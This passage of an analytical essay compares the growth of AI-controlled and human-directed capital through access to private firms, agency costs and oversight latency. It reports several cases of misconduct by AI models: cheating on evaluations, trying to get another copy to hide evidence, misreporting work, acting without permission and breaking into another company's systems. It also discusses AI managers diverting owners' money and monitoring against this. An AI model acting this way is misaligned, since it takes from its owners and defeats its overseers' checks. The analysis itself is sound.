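Higher returns are also only one source of large fortunes. *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?* compares the richest 0.1% of Norwegian households with the median household between the ages of 45 and 64, using data from 1993 to 2019. Returns account for 28% of the difference in wealth, higher saving rates for 36% and inheritance for 31%.

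### Firms that are closed to most investors

The fourth condition often fails for fast-growing young firms because many of them are private (their shares don't trade on a stock exchange). Trammell and Patel explain that founders, early employees and private investors get most of the gains while such a firm is growing quickly. The public gets a small part indirectly, for example through shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

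They link the rise to secret technology, which makes up a growing share of firms' value. Outsiders can't easily value this technology, and publishing the details would help competitors. A large investor can pay experts to inspect a firm, and will therefore offer more for its shares than small investors on a public market would.

*Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* (Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist, 2026) estimates how much unequal access to investments adds to wealth inequality. In its model, everyone earns a common return, but only the richest 1% can also invest in innovative private firms. The top 1% held about 23% of American wealth in 1979 and 36% in 2015. The model reproduces nearly 9 of those 13 percentage points, and at least half of the rise in every variant tested. When everyone has the same access, it produces less than 1 point. The result depends on the strong assumptions that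 nobody below the top 1% has access and that the value of private firms' patents can be inferred from the patents of listed firms.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the yearly value of access. Innovation added about 2% a year to total household wealth, and private firms produced 39% of that value in 2015. If all of the private part went to the top 1%, it raised their yearly return by around 2 points. An advantage of that size would matter a great deal if it lasted, but so far it has been an advantage of rich humans over other humans. AI-controlled capital would gain it only by growing large enough and finding founders willing to sell. Human owners would be at a disadvantage in access if AI systems started the best new firms and raised money only from one another.

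Trammell and Patel suggest that AI might also open up these markets by making secret technology easier to value or by making it cheaper to combine many people's small savings. Governments could help by letting banks invest deposits more freely or by making it easier for firms to list on an exchange. Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap will disappear entirely, because if a few people owned nearly everything, firms would have little reason to go to the trouble of selling shares to everyone else.

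### New kinds of capital

Even investors who are free to buy anything may miss the companies that grow most. Human owners could try to keep up by holding an index fund, which owns a little of every company on a list, but Millidge, in the essay on capital ownership discussed earlier, argues that no index covers the whole economy. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 holds large, established American companies, while most of the growth in a technological revolution goes to new ones. Even a specialist can't buy a piece of every start-up in Silicon Valley. A pension fund can reach some of them through venture capital funds, but intermediaries take part of the returns at each step.

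Some newcomers hardly need investors. Millidge describes industrialists who bought a single factory or mine with a small loan and used its profits to buy the next. Nobody else could have bought a large stake in these businesses while they were cheap.

Millidge's landed aristocrats faced the same difficulty. They understood farmland, whose yields were fairly predictable, and charged tenants nearly everything the land produced beyond what the tenants needed to live. Factories and railways were riskier but much more profitable. Landowners could have sold or mortgaged their estates to invest in them, but couldn't easily capture the gains through rent, because only the industrialist knew what a factory on a given site would earn.

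Readers of the essay disagreed about what became of the aristocrats. One objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families who kept their position. The second reader estimated that about 1% of Europeans belonged to the landowning class in the eighteenth century. If even 0.1% of people in the United Kingdom still lived that way, there would be about 68,000 of them. The country has about 1,500 nobles, and the reader doubted that most of them live off their land. Neither reader had data on what happened to the families' money. They could both be right, since a family can stay rich while its share of the nation's wealth falls sharply.

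We can't tell from this example how much of the decline came from lack of access. An aristocrat who kept his fields because he enjoyed being a landlord could have bought railway shares but chose not to. Others may have spent the money or divided it among many children. Human owners with good AI would be better placed than any of them, because their AI could search for promising new firms as well as a rival's could.

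But searching doesn't help if the founders don't sell. Suppose all capital together grows by 10% in a year, and 2 of those 10 points come from firms too young for outsiders to buy. If AIs control 1% of all capital, including 1% of these young firms, their share doesn't change. If they control all of the young firms, their share rises from 1% to almost 3% in that year. The second case is extreme, but it shows why it matters who the founders are. A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay, citing Millidge, makes a similar point against them. The reader expects new capital to end up with AIs, so that the human share, including that of the heirs of today's rich, falls to roughly nothing.

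### What a temporary lead leaves behind

Many of these advantages come from being early. Suppose two funds start with $100 million each, and one gets a new model four months before the other. If it grows faster by 20 percentage points a year during those months, it ends up about 7% larger, because a third of 20 points is 6.7. Both funds then use the same model and grow at the same rate, so a century later the first is still about 7% larger, though the difference in dollars may be enormous.

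Human owners might instead be four months behind all the time, as users of open models are now. If returns depend only on how good one's own model is, this costs nothing while returns are steady. When returns are rising, the human owners earn today what AI-controlled capital earned four months ago. If returns rise by 3 points a year, they are 1 point behind. The gap closes once returns stop rising, and the whole loss is

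total loss = length of the lag × total rise in returns

For a rise from 5% to 25%, this is a third of a year times 20 percentage points, or about 7% again, whether the rise takes two years or twenty. AI-controlled capital that started as 1% of all wealth would end as about 1.07%.

The calculation fails where returns depend on being better than other investors. If a share is briefly too cheap, the fund with the best model buys it first, and the fund with the second-best model misses the trade. A fund whose model is always four months behind would miss these trades every year, even if models had almost stopped improving. How much the fund loses depends on how much of the return on capital comes from such trades rather than from owning assets that produce income.

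An early lead can also last. *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate* describes a scenario in which everyone gets the same powerful AI at the same moment and tells it to make as much money as possible. Some AIs happen to choose better ideas. They use the profits to enter industries such as chip manufacturing, where cost and know-how keep latecomers out. The fastest-growing business keeps absorbing others, and in the end a single conglomerate may own everything worth owning. Each person's share of the conglomerate depends on their starting capital, how early they invested and how lucky their AI was.

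Even this wouldn't necessarily cause a lasting growth gap. If anyone can buy the conglomerate's shares, latecomers who do so will see their money grow as fast as the founders' does. The share price already reflects the company's strong position, so the founders keep their earlier gain but don't earn a higher return from then on. If the conglomerate stays private, latecomers have to invest in whatever is left, and their money may grow more slowly permanently. The parity claim would then be false if the insiders were AIs and they refused human money, however good the human owners' own AI was.

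## Agency costs: what owners lose when an AI manages for them

A human owner who has the same AI model, data and investment openings as an AI-controlled fund still has to get the model to act in her interest. Economists call her the principal and whoever manages for her the agent. Adam Smith described the problem in 1776, writing that nobody should expect company directors to guard other people's money as anxiously as business partners guard their own. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) opens with this passage and then defines the costs of having such a manager.

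### Monitoring, bonding and residual loss

In their definition, an agency relationship is a contract in which a principal engages an agent to perform some service and leaves part of the decisions to the agent. If both are trying to do well for themselves, the agent will sometimes choose what the principal would not have chosen. The agency cost is the sum of three amounts:

- Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and controlling the agent. Budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules count as monitoring too.
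- Bonding costs are what the agent spends on guaranteeing that it won't harm the principal, or that it will compensate her if it does.
- Residual loss is the money value of whatever difference remains between the agent's decisions and the best ones for the principal.

The woman with the $100 million fund lost half a percentage point a year, or $500,000, to agency costs. In an invented breakdown, she pays $150,000 for a second AI to check the first one's trades and an accountant to review the results. The company that supplies the manager spends $50,000 on audits and insurance and adds this to her fee. The other $300,000 is residual loss, which never appears on a bill. Even without stealing, her manager might take more risk than she wanted, search less thoroughly than it could, or report a poor investment as a sound one.

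Owners can easily extend monitoring from human managers to AI, but not bonding, in which managers put something of their own at risk. A human manager can put her savings into the fund she runs, and she risks her career and her freedom if she steals from it. An AI that owns nothing has nothing comparable to lose. Its developer could insure the clients, but could hardly cover a fault that affected most of them at once.

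An AI with property of its own could post a bond that it would forfeit if caught taking the owner's money. If it could take $1 million with a one-in-four chance of being caught and having to return it, the bond would have to be at least $3 million to eliminate the expected gain from theft. Owners who wanted this kind of guarantee would therefore need managers that were already rich.

### The AI's own managers

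A manager who owns a tenth of a firm loses only ten cents of each dollar she wastes, while a sole owner loses the whole dollar. Jensen and Meckling conclude that a firm with outside investors is worth less than it would be if its manager owned all of it. An AI that invests for itself seems to avoid all of these agency costs because, like a sole owner, it manages its own capital.

A large fund has to divide its work. Jensen and Meckling argue that agency costs arise at every level of an organisation because a manager can't perfectly control the people whose help she needs. An AI has the same problem if it relies on other agents, whether software or people.

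*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies principal-agent theory to a supervisor AI that splits a task among several others and combines their answers. Each sub-agent has read material that the supervisor hasn't. The supervisor can't predict a sub-agent's behavior from its internal numbers, and may see only a selective account of its reasoning. If the supervisor checked everything, it would save little by delegating.

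One illustration of agency costs is a gold mine whose owner can't see how hard the miner works. The mine yields $2,000 in a good outcome and $500 in a bad one, and hard work raises the chance of a good outcome from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage, the miner shirks and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a good outcome makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433. The bonus costs the owner $67 on average, and part of that is more than was needed to compensate the miner for the effort. A supervisor AI could use similar incentives with its sub-agents and would have similar costs.

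Rauba and colleagues argue by analogy and do not measure how much supervisors lose. The analogy is strongest where sub-agents have different aims, and here an AI that employs its own copies may have an advantage. Copies that all want the world to contain more paperclips have no reason to cheat one another, though even identical copies do if each wants its own account to grow. Honest copies can still do poor work, which the supervisor has to find.

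Choosing a successor is a harder problem. An AI that controls a fund today will be out of date within months, so it must eventually hand the money to a newer model or fall behind. If the newer model turns out to have different aims, the original AI has lost the entire fund from its own point of view. The original AI therefore faces much the same choice as the owner who could earn 12% with a model she suspected or 9% with an older one she trusted. It may understand the newer model better than she does, but nobody has shown that an AI can reliably pass on its aims.

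Both kinds of fund also depend on human suppliers, such as builders, lawyers and power companies. A contractor who overcharges a human-directed fund will presumably overcharge an AI-controlled one too. The AI might be easier to cheat, because contracts are enforced in court and an AI without legal standing can't sue. When either fund buys shares in an ordinary company, it is another outside shareholder that knows less than the management.

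Most agency costs therefore cancel out of the growth gap. If the human owner loses half a point a year to her AI, and the AI-controlled fund loses a fifth of a point keeping its copies and successors loyal, agency costs add 0.3 points a year to the gap. They could narrow the gap for a while if AI-controlled funds had to work through unreliable human intermediaries.

### What managers know that owners don't

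In his essay on capital ownership, Millidge gives reasons to expect large agency costs when an AI manages for human owners. AI managers would have the advantages in speed and information mentioned earlier, and they would run firms in the new industries that investors understand least. He writes that shareholders' power mostly protects them only from the worst abuses.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz raises the same doubt about Trammell and Patel's scenario. He thinks it implicitly assumes that humans can make sensible investment decisions "in a world in which their minds are overmatched". He expects AIs that can own capital to end up with all of it, because the best returns would go to AIs that have instructions to earn them. But a human owner can give her AI the same instructions, so his conclusion holds only if her AI won't follow them or she will interfere with it.

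An investor can know less than the manager without earning a lower return. If buyers expect a firm's managers to waste a tenth of its profits, they will pay about a tenth less for its shares and earn a normal return on what they paid. The founder who sells the shares bears the cost of the expected waste, so she gains from convincing buyers that it will be small. Jensen and Meckling use this kind of reasoning to explain why people buy shares when managers don't maximise a firm's value, and why managers voluntarily publish accounts and hire auditors.

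A discount on the purchase price protects human investors only against waste they foresee, and only when they buy. An owner who already holds a fund gets no discount when its manager becomes harder to watch each year, and if she sells, the buyer will ask for one.

### How a small leak compounds

Millidge expects human owners to miss some of the new value even if they start with every asset and act together as a monopoly. To capture all of it, they would have to charge each AI the most it could pay, and they wouldn't know how much that was.

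Suppose human owners have a monopoly on data centres, and ten AI-run firms want to rent one each. Before rent, the firms would earn $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million. The owners can't tell the firms apart, so they charge them all the same rent. The most they can collect is $30 million, for example by charging $6 million per data centre. Five firms pay that rent, earn $40 million in total and keep $10 million. The owners lose a quarter of the value produced, even though no firm has broken a contract.

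An AI landlord that knew as little about its tenants would lose just as much. This kind of loss therefore doesn't make human-directed capital grow more slowly than AI-controlled capital used in the same way, though it does give AIs new capital to invest. A disloyal AI manager has both effects, because it lowers its owner's return and keeps the difference.

Suppose all capital earns the same return r, nobody consumes anything, and AI managers keep a fraction L of the returns on human-directed capital. The managers reinvest what they keep at the same rate. Total wealth then grows at r, while the human owners' wealth grows at only (1 − L)r. By the time total wealth has doubled, the owners' wealth has grown by a factor of 2^(1 − L), so

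owners' new share = owners' old share × 2^(−L)

Their share halves after 1/L doublings of total wealth.

| Share of returns that managers keep | Doublings until the owners' share halves | Owners' share after ten doublings, as a fraction of the original | Owners' wealth after ten doublings, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 93% | 955 |
| 5% | 20 | 71% | 724 |
| 20% | 5 | 25% | 256 |
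| 50% | 2 | 3% | 32 |

Millidge describes the decline as geometric, which matches the formula. At any constant rate of loss, the human share eventually falls close to zero. In the earlier example, a 1% loss per round halved the human share in 69 rounds. If total wealth grows by a factor of about 2.7 each round, it doubles 100 times over those 69 rounds.

But "eventually" covers a wide range. Five doublings would multiply the world's wealth by 32, while a hundred would multiply it by about 10^30, which is hard to take seriously as a forecast. A 20% leak would halve the owners' share in about 69 years if growth is 5% a year, and in about 14 years if growth is 25%. Millidge is right that fast growth speeds up the loss, but the size of the leak matters at least as much. If established owners keep less than half of new value, as he guesses, the leak is above 50% and their share would halve in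 under two doublings.

That guess comes from the industrial revolution and Silicon Valley, where the newcomers who gained were human. The same leak would shift wealth from humans to AIs only if AIs kept the money. Today, an owner pays a fee to an AI company whose shareholders are people, and the model that did the work receives nothing. L in the formula can be above zero only if AI managers can keep some of the money they manage and invest it for their own ends.

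### Do smarter agents take more?

Robin Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) disputes the idea that more capable agents are more dangerous to their principals. Hanson, an economist, was responding to an essay by Paul Christiano in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as reported profits, and some come to seek influence for its own sake, until humans have lost control. Hanson read this as a prediction of enormous agency rents. An agency rent is what an agent earns beyond the least it would take to hire it, such as the part of the miner's bonus that exceeds the cost of effort.

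Hanson expects such losses to grow roughly in line with the work done. If AI agents produce twice as much, owners lose about twice as much to them and are still better off. He lists many conditions that make agents harder to manage. Agents may hide what they know and do, results may depend heavily on luck, an agent may have no close substitutes, or agents may coordinate easily with one another. He does not list intelligence, and economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who typically extract only modest rents.

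Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune. He doubts that the child would be worse off with smarter managers to choose from. He argues that, because the literature on agency problems is so large, anyone who thinks AI agents are radically different should have to explain why.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reply that researchers in this field rarely study a principal less capable than the agent. After a long search and conversations with specialists in contract theory, they found two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. A reader pointed out that they don't describe how they searched. The models also assume that courts will enforce contracts, and usually that the principal knows every action open to the agent. They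 don't fit well when an owner's AI can do things she has never thought of.

Carlier and Davidson also call the models brittle, because small changes in the assumptions can change the results completely. They conclude that nobody should expect a general answer to how large AI agency rents will be. Rents should be higher when tasks are opaque and complex, and lower when agents compete, which AI agents may do fiercely because an AI is so easy to copy. An owner could auction the job among nearly identical AI managers and hire the one that demanded the smallest rent.

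In the comments, Hanson objected that people can make the complaint about brittle models against any theory. He said he had claimed only that those who expect AI to be different bear the burden of argument, not that the literature proves rents will be small. Wei Dai asked why any rent would survive if agents bid against each other for the work. Carlier answered that competition would have to be close to perfect to remove it entirely.

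Miners in the gold mine may also keep a rent because the owner can't pay a wage below zero. If miners could pay to get the job, they would compete until they had offered the owner whatever the bonus was worth beyond their effort, but miners without savings can't pay. An AI manager with no money of its own couldn't either. It would extract a rent only if it wanted something it could gain from the job, such as extra computing power for its own purposes.

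Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he hadn't predicted unusually high rents. He said ordinary rents would be enough to enrich AI systems as a group, and humans would then face a powerful competitor for the first time. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Hanson allows in his own essay that AIs might save their earnings and collectively come to control most capital, which he calls a well-known concern.

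So the two disagree less than they seem to. Losses that grow in proportion to output, as Hanson expects, are a constant L. If L is 20%, human owners are 256 times richer after ten doublings but have a quarter of their original share. These losses could make them poorer in absolute terms only if L rose above 100%, and Hanson is right that nothing in the literature suggests this. But the literature also gives no reason to think L will be close to zero, and a moderate L is enough to make the owners' share collapse.

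### Copying, testing and logging

Human owners can test and control an AI in ways that are impossible with a human fund manager. They can run a thousand copies of a candidate through simulated markets before trusting it with money. They can record every instruction it receives and every order it places, rerun a decision with one fact changed, and go back to an earlier version if a new one behaves badly.

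These tools would help most where investment results are least informative. Suppose a manager quietly costs its owner 2 points a year, and the fund's return varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 15 points. To distinguish the loss from bad luck with the usual statistical confidence (two standard errors), she needs about

(2 × 15 / 2)² = 225 years

of results. If she also has a twin fund that makes almost the same trades, so that the difference between the two varies by only 3 points a year, she needs about 9 years. Copies in a simulation could provide the equivalent of centuries in an afternoon.

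But tests of this kind are useful only if the AI behaves the same way in a simulation as it does with real money. Copies of a model also share its faults, so a thousand copies passing a test does not amount to a thousand independent results, and a hidden flaw in one copy is a problem for every owner who uses the model. An owner also can't read millions of lines of records herself. She would probably hire another AI to do it, but she would have to check that AI's loyalty too, and its review would take time.

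### What current AI agents do with their instructions

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR used software tasks to try to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task ruled out. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

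The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. An investor could have a similar problem with an AI manager's track record. If some of the apparent successes aren't real, she may not know whether the manager is brilliant or is fairly good and misreports its results.

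METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had caught incidents by monitoring its own use of the model and had told METR about them, so METR thought that more dangerous tendencies would probably have come to light too. This supports the case for logging. But METR warned that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. The incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and the model often seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. METR says outsiders can't rule out that a model has learned to avoid detection unless they have deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary investor will never have. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

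OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reported that it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely than its predecessor to act without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

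In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and avoiding "laziness". An AI managing capital might give up on a promising deal at the first obstacle, or it might sign a contract that nobody authorised. Either fault can add to the residual loss, and training that reduces one may increase the other.

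The decision also shows how a developer can bear some of the cost of checking for all its customers at once. OpenAI gave up a release and spent nearly two months on a replacement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and that its intended uses include financial modelling. OpenAI says documents and spreadsheets made with the new model follow the user's directions more closely, but this is the company's own description, and it concerns office work rather than control of a fund.

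None of this evidence gives a value for L. METR tested software tasks, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could entrust money to it. A count of rule-breaking can't be converted into percentage points of return, because one unauthorised trade might ruin a fund while another made a profit. The reports include only misbehaviour that somebody detected, and they don't compare the models with human fund managers, who also exceed their authority and misreport results. A direct test would give copies of one model identical portfolios, give only some of the copies an opportunity to divert money, and compare what the owners ended up with.

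Even if the owners did poorly, not all of their shortfall would count towards the growth gap, because an AI-controlled fund running on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol might also lose money by acting on false reports from its sub-agents.

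## Oversight latency: what waiting for human decisions costs

Even a perfectly loyal AI will lose time if it has to wait for its owner to approve its decisions. This delay is called oversight latency. An AI that controls its own capital doesn't need approval, so it could finish the same work and reinvest the proceeds sooner, compounding its returns more often.

### How waiting slows growth

Suppose a fund invests all its money, collects the proceeds and invests them again. If each cycle earns a return G (0.03 for 3%) and takes T days, the fund's daily growth rate is

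ln(1 + G) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the work also waits W days for a human in every cycle, the rate falls to ln(1 + G) / (T + W). The fund therefore loses a fraction W / (T + W) of its growth, whatever G is.

Suppose a fund builds factories that each take the AI one day to plan and 90 days to construct. If the owner takes two days each to approve the site, the design and the building contract, the cycle lengthens from 91 days to 97, which cuts the growth rate by about 6%. A fund that would otherwise have grown at 12% a year grows at about 11.3%. The woman with the $100 million fund in the earlier example lost half a percentage point a year to waiting, which corresponds to adding about four days to a 91-day cycle.

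The same three approvals would lengthen the cycle of a fund that writes software or trades shares from 0.1 days (2.4 hours) to 6.1 days, so the fund would grow 61 times more slowly. If each cycle earned 0.01%, the fund would grow at 36.5% a year without approvals and 0.6% with them.

| Cycle without waiting | Growth lost to three approvals of two days each | Growth lost to three approvals of 30 minutes each |
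|---|---|---|
| 0.1 days | 98% | 38% |
| 1 day | 86% | 6% |
| 10 days | 38% | 0.6% |
| 91 days | 6% | 0.07% |
| 2 years | 0.8% | 0.01% |

These figures assume that the return per cycle stays the same. In practice, a good price may be gone after two days, and the owner then loses the whole return on that trade. An approval can also raise the return if the owner catches a mistake. Her three approvals would make up for the return lost to waiting if they raised the return on each factory from about 3.04% to 3.24%. In the fast cycle, they would have to raise it from 0.01% to about 0.61%.

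The formula also assumes that the money sits idle while the AI waits. An owner can avoid much of this idle time. If she makes all three decisions at once, she adds two days to the factory cycle instead of six and loses about 2% of her growth. If she approves the next factory while builders are still working on the current one, she may lose no growth.

### What speed is worth in share trading

Economists have measured the value of speed in high-frequency trading, in which computers place orders within tiny fractions of a second. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) studied latency arbitrage, the profit that goes to whoever reacts first to public news. For example, when the price of American share-index futures jumps in Chicago, some related prices elsewhere are briefly out of date. The fastest trader buys at the old price before the seller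 can withdraw the offer.

Ordinary market records don't show these races because they leave out the losers' failed orders. Aquilina and colleagues obtained all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. They looked for races, in which at least two traders competed for the same share at the same price and some succeeded while others failed. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had about 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute. The winner was most often 5 to 10 millionths of a second ahead, and the average race was worth about £2.

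A person who takes a quarter of a second to press a button is at least 25,000 times too slow to win a trading race decided by 10 microseconds or less. The firms that win these races have human owners, who let their programs trade without approval. So human owners can already match any rival's speed where they are willing to give up approving each trade.

The races are worth about £60 million a year in the United Kingdom and, by Aquilina and colleagues' extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. The total depends on how much other people trade (in London it was about 0.004% of the value of all trades), so a winner can't enlarge it by bringing more capital. A $1 billion fund that won the entire $5 billion would grow sixfold in a year, but the same $5 billion would add only half a percentage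 point to the return of a $1 trillion fund. Winners also have to pay for the microwave links and specialised hardware that keep them ahead.

Exchanges could remove most of the profit from trading millionths of a second faster by collecting orders for a moment and matching them together. But that profit, which comes from share trading alone, is poor evidence of what an owner loses by answering in two days instead of an hour. She might miss the chance to buy a company or a plot of land, and nobody seems to have measured how often that would happen.

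### Where people hold up AI work today

Software development offers the best evidence on delays of hours and days. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the program. AI can now write these changes much faster than people can read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. More cautiously, the researchers estimate that AI use explains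 an increase of about 1.5 times.

The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times over the same period, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. After the AI goal was set, pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to a decision. Delays were worst for pull requests that received a written human comment. The slowest tenth of these took more than about 63 hours from first draft to completion before the surge, more than 114 hours at the peak, and more than 73 hours in 2026.

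The company mostly kept up by letting work skip human review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reversals of earlier changes didn't become more common, though He and colleagues can't rule out hidden defects or higher maintenance costs. An investment firm in the same position might also stop checking rather than put up with long queues, which would keep oversight latency low but reduce oversight.

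Longer waits for review can cancel out the time that AI saves. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard, in which developers with AI produced 30% more code but showed no statistically significant increase in finished software. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 days to 10.48. A developer who saved a day of writing would still have finished more than two days later than before.

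In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found the same pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents made 180% more commits (small saved changes to code), but they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases.

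Their explanation is that each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with effort that AI supplies only in part, such as reviewing changes or preparing a release. More code can't easily make up for a shortage of review. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, which is zero if one input can't replace the other at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. If human effort stays fixed at that value, even an unlimited supply of code can multiply the next stage's output by at most

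(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output initially rises when the supply of code rises by 1%. Free and unlimited code increases that output by only 26% if θ is 0.5, and slightly more than doubles it if θ is 0.9.

If AI could also do the later stages well, an AI-controlled software firm could avoid this limit, and so could a human owner who let her AI do them. The difference between 180% and 30% overstates what she loses by insisting on approvals, because people at the later stages also do work that AI can't yet do reliably. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers expect better AI to ease these bottlenecks.

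Human intervention can also give the AI help it needs. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. The figure covers six months of work inside OpenAI's research organisation. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the tasks and left out those with uncertain outcomes. It doesn't report how long the agents waited.

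If a human's intervention saved a task that the agent would have failed, any delay was worth it. An AI-controlled fund using the same agent would have to hire a person, find a better AI or accept the failure. So a high rate of intervention doesn't by itself mean that human owners are at a disadvantage. That depends on how many of those tasks would have succeeded without intervention, and how much sooner.

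### A delay chosen for safety

OpenAI slowed its work in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

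OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. On 7 August, it placed further restrictions on Astra, a model it suspected of having critical hacking abilities. It reports that in the following week, the computing power its reinforcement learning teams used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The computing power they used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Most of the chips were therefore still in use, though presumably on work that OpenAI valued less.

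Investors can also earn a lower return elsewhere while they wait for a decision. If a fund that normally earns 12% a year keeps its money in an account paying 4% for two weeks, it ends up about 0.3% smaller than it would have been. Like a temporary lead in AI models, a single pause changes the fund's size but not its later growth rate.

A pause can cost more if competitors carry on and the leader gets most of the profit. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models became too capable for it to control, but withdrew the commitment in February 2026. An AI-controlled developer might also pause, since it would lose everything if a new model took over its systems. But if it didn't care about harm to outsiders, it would have no reason of its own to pause for their sake.

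### Approving rules, checking samples and auditing afterwards

An owner who wants less delay can approve rules in advance. She might let her AI buy shares in any listed company as long as no holding exceeds 1% of the fund. This removes the wait for every purchase within the rule, and leaves her to decide on exceptions and on changes to the rule itself. If a fraction p of cycles still waits W days, the average cycle takes

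T + pW

days. In the 0.1-day cycle, if one cycle in a hundred waits six days, the average is 0.16 days. The fund loses 38% of its growth, compared with 98% when every cycle waits. To keep the loss below 6%, she would have to cut the exceptions to about one in a thousand. In the factory cycle, exceptions would hardly matter.

Rules can also go out of date. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB points out that AI agents act much faster than people update the policies governing them. An AI could keep following a limit on property loans for weeks after a crash had made the limit foolish. It might also spot an opportunity that a rule forbids and have to wait for people to change the rule.

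Checking a sample works best for many small, similar decisions. If the owner holds back one cycle in twenty for a six-day review, the average cycle lengthens from 0.1 to 0.4 days, so the fund still grows a quarter as fast as it would without review. If she lets the sampled decisions go ahead and reads them later, she removes the wait. Either way, the sample has only a 5% chance of including a single decision that ruins the fund.

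AI reviewers remove most of the waiting. OpenAI's monitoring system checks its agents' work as they produce it and passes suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. The system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. For a fund that spends 0.1% of its wealth a year on AI, this would cost 0.02% of its wealth a year, which counts as an agency cost.

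Some false alarms will still interrupt work. OpenAI warns that the monitors it uses with customers may stop legitimate tasks, including long-running agent tasks. A ChatGPT user may have to review the action before the task continues. If a company has connected Astra to its own software, the task stops. A fund that ran overnight could lose hours this way unless somebody was on duty.

People are slow partly because they sleep and have other work to do. In *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, a short commentary on supervising agents, Neely (2026) points out that an agent may be idle only because its supervisor has gone home for the night. A large fund could hire reviewers in several time zones, which might cut a two-day wait to an hour or two. A small owner would have to share such a service with others. Faster answers would help only if the reviewers still read what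 they approved.

Auditing decisions afterwards lets the AI act without waiting. This suits decisions that the owner can reverse cheaply, such as buying a widely traded share. But if the owner audits every 91 days, a fund with a 0.1-day cycle completes about 900 cycles between audits. By the next audit, money sent to a fraudulent company may be impossible to recover.

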